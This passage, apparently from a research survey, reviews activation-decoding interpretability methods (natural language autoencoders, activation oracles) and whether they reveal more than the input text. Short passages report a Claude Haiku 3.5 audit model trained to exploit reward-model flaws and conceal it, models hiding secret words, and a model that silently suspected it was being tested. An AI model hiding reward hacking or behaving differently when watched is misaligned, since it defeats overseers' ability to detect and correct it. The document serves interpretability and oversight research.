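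The natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, produces descriptions without labelled questions. It has two parts, both built from the target model. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor tries to recover h from z alone. Training reduces the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to better reconstructions. Some early runs drifted into garbled text that still reconstructed well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on text summaries written by Claude, which gave an R² of 0.3 to 0.4 for the reconstruction. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

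The NLA's descriptions often get details wrong, but they have led to findings that researchers could confirm by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

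### Answering from the text instead of the activations

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) raised the central objection to these decoders in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* The decoder could recover the target's input text from the activations and then answer from its own knowledge. We would then learn nothing about the target that we could not learn by reading the input.

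They tested this on a task from earlier work, in which the target reads a text about a subject, such as the United States, and the decoder has to give a related fact, such as the currency. Llama 3.1 8B was both target and decoder. They compared a decoder trained on the LatentQA data with an ordinary Llama that received the text and no activations. In a third condition, another model reconstructed the text from the activations of layer 15, and an ordinary Llama answered from that reconstruction. These are the shares of correct answers:

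| Fact | Decoder with activations | Llama with the text | Llama with reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country of a dish | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Position of an athlete | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Sport of an athlete | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

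With Ministral-8B, the model that saw only the text did better, scoring 0.68 on average against the decoder's 0.61. The tie on Llama means this task can't show whether the decoder reconstructs the text. The decoder's lead on athletes is weak evidence that it does more than reconstruct the text, because the scoring counted only the first 20 tokens of each answer, and an ordinary Llama tends to give longer answers than a decoder trained to be brief.

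To separate the two sources, Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a collection of biographies of invented people. They fine-tuned the target, but not the decoder, on these biographies, then prompted the decoder for attributes such as a person's country or favourite food. When the attributes fitted the cultural background of the names, the decoder got 72% of countries right despite having no training on these people. When the attributes were shuffled among the people, its accuracy on countries fell to 3%. With invented names and invented attributes, it got nothing right.

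Another possible explanation for the zeros is that the activations did not hold the facts in a readable form. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on a larger version of the data with at most ten values per attribute, and it reached only 18% to 38% accuracy. In a more informative experiment, they did the reverse, teaching the invented facts to the decoder and giving it activations from an ordinary Llama that had never seen them. Averaged over the six attributes, the decoder gave the "correct" answer 27% of the time, compared with 24% when the target had learned the facts too. Guessing among a few values accounts for some of this, but the values can only have come from the decoder's memory.

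### Later tests

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the PersonaQA test with shuffled attributes, using their more broadly trained oracles. The target's input was only "My name is" followed by the name. The oracles' accuracy was about 14% on the open models, compared with 5% for an untrained decoder, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores are low, but the oracles could not have got the answers from the name or their own knowledge. The scores may be low partly because the facts were hard to retrieve. The fine-tuned targets answered open-ended questions about the people with over 80% accuracy but were near chance on yes-or-no versions.

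The oracles did worse in other tests. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave Qwen3-32B problems with and without a necessary piece of information. They collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in the model's reasoning on both versions of a problem, and asked the oracle whether anything was missing. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions on 53 of the 54 phrases.

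They also used the oracle to try to recover what Qwen withheld in its censored answers about topics such as the Tiananmen protests. An ordinary Qwen model given the conversation did about as well as the oracle, and the oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations. The oracle's training had apparently weakened the censorship it inherited from Qwen, so its answers were not evidence of what Qwen's activations contained.

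*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) traced part of the poor record to scoring. Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "no" to everything, which gave an accuracy of 0.50 in one test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). But the probabilities they assigned to "yes" and "no" still separated the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83. Better training data and activations from several layers also improved the oracles, including on a test that uses identical tokens from different contexts. An oracle that recovers only the nearby tokens would fail that test, but one that recovers earlier text could still pass, because a transformer's vector at each position also depends on everything before it.

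When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks, the oracles consistently matched linear probes but never significantly exceeded them. The researchers also trained a decoder that received the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and don't regard it as strong evidence.

NLAs raise the same difficulty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, reading descriptions of 50 random tokens per transcript. The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced such a suspicion. It also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The descriptions contained less suspicion when the researchers made prompts more realistic,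 and more when they added a steering vector for being tested.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a state encoding a prompt's artificial style or a benchmark's format would respond to these changes in the same way. The steering result doesn't settle this, because the vector came from a prompt that says the model is being tested, and adding it makes the activations resemble those for text about tests. A verbaliser that only recovered text would then mention tests too.

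In the newest study, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. The documents do contain this information, since the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the document alone. The descriptions made the information more usable for Qwen, but the verbaliser had gone through long training and the Qwen that read the documents had not. A fairer control would train a second copy of Qwen for just as long to describe documents.

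### When the decoder can repeat the model's computation

Conditional V-information, with the text as the baseline, measures what the target's activations add to the text. If the decoder family can run the target's layers and then do whatever it would have done with the activations, this quantity is zero, and the data processing inequality holds again for the same reason. A copy of the target comes close to meeting this condition because it contains those layers. Suppose the target reads "17 × 23" and the decoder reports 391 from the activations at some layer. This success is equally compatible with the target having computed the product by that layer and with the decoder having recovered the two factors and multiplied them itself.

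The condition can fail in two ways. First, the target and decoder together can apply more layers of computation than the decoder alone. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so an oracle that receives activations from layer 18 after its own second layer still has 34 layers left. The answer is then computed from the text through 52 layers, compared with 36 for a copy that reads the text itself. Second, fine-tuning can put facts into the target's weights that the decoder's weights lack. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concludes from its own definitions that such fine-tuned secrets are the only case where a monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript.

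The reconstructor in an NLA can repeat the computation too, because it starts as a copy of the target model's layers up to the one under study. If the verbaliser quotes enough of the input, the reconstructor can produce a similar activation by processing the quotation. Training therefore rewards descriptions of the text as well as descriptions of what the model computed from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some quotation, but note that descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, too few to repeat the longer inputs in full. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions became less informative about mathematical methods and the period of a book after early training, although the reconstructions kept improving.

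### A test that separates the sources

A sound test needs a property that the target model's training determines and that the decoder can't infer from the input or its own knowledge. One way to get this is to fine-tune 20 copies of a model, each on a different, randomly chosen secret word. The researcher gives every copy the same text, then asks a decoder trained only on the original model to name each copy's secret word from its activations. A decoder that ignores the activations, or uses them only to recover the text, answers in the same way for every copy. Each answer can be right for only one copy, so the decoder's expected accuracy is at most 5%. Accuracy reliably above 5% must come from differences that fine-tuning made in the activations.

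Several controls guard against mistakes in the set-up:

- An input-only decoder receives the text instead of the activations, with the same training. If it scores above 5%, the text gives the secret away.
- For properties that can be worked out from the text, a second decoder trains on activations from an untrained network. If it does as well, the target's training has not demonstrably contributed anything.
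- For secrets, an untrained network is a weak control because it has none to reveal. Activations from the original model are more useful, since they show which words the decoder tends to name anyway.
- Exchanging the activations of two copies should exchange the decoder's answers.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that narrow fine-tuning leaves strong traces in a model's activations, even on the first few tokens of random text, and that simple tools can identify the subject of the training from these traces. A decoder may therefore succeed on narrowly fine-tuned models but fail on a secret that a model acquired in ordinary training. To weaken the traces, Karvonen and colleagues used Taboo models whose fine-tuning data was 90% general conversation.

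The published evaluations meet the main requirement to different degrees:

| Evaluation | Could a good reader get the answer from the text? | Could the decoder already know it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currencies, athletes and other facts (Li and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No gain from activations |
| PersonaQA, shuffled or invented (Li and colleagues) | No | No | 0–8% with the LatentQA decoder |
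| PersonaQA, shuffled (Karvonen and colleagues) | No | No | About 14%, or 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Taboo (Karvonen and colleagues) | No | No | 21% |
| Bad advice (Karvonen and colleagues) | No | No | Kind of advice identified |
| Instructions in base64 (Karvonen and colleagues) | Yes, by decoding them | No | 59% |
| Author's age, period, native language (Bazzani and Mossing) | Yes | No | Better than Qwen with the text |

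Taboo, the bad-advice models and both versions of PersonaQA have the right design, and oracles succeeded to some extent on three of these four. The base64 task doesn't have that design, because a decoder that recovers the prompt can decode the instruction itself. None of these studies includes a random-network control in its main results. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares copies directly in a newer Taboo experiment. A verbaliser trained on the original model read three fine-tuned copies that had processed the same text, and it gave a different answer for each.

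Anthropic's best-known audit does not meet the requirement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. AI agents with an NLA found the cause of the model's behaviour without access to the training data. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the audited model, so it had the same hidden knowledge in its own weights. The researchers could test whether this verbaliser still mentions flaws in reward models when given activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. They could also use a verbaliser trained on the ordinary model, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs reconstruct the activations of lightly fine-tuned copies almost as well as those of the original.

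Sharing weights with the model it reads doesn't always help a decoder. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that an oracle trained on top of a model with a hidden word rarely recovers that word. This may be because the oracle inherited the model's training to keep the word secret.

So far, the evidence is negative for behaviour that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary use of language models and measured how edits to the prompt affected it. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict from the original transcript whether an edit would change the behaviour. Whether it does depends on the target's training, and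 predictions from the transcript alone serve as the input-only baseline. No activation oracle, NLA or sparse autoencoder improved the predictions for either of the two targets. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.
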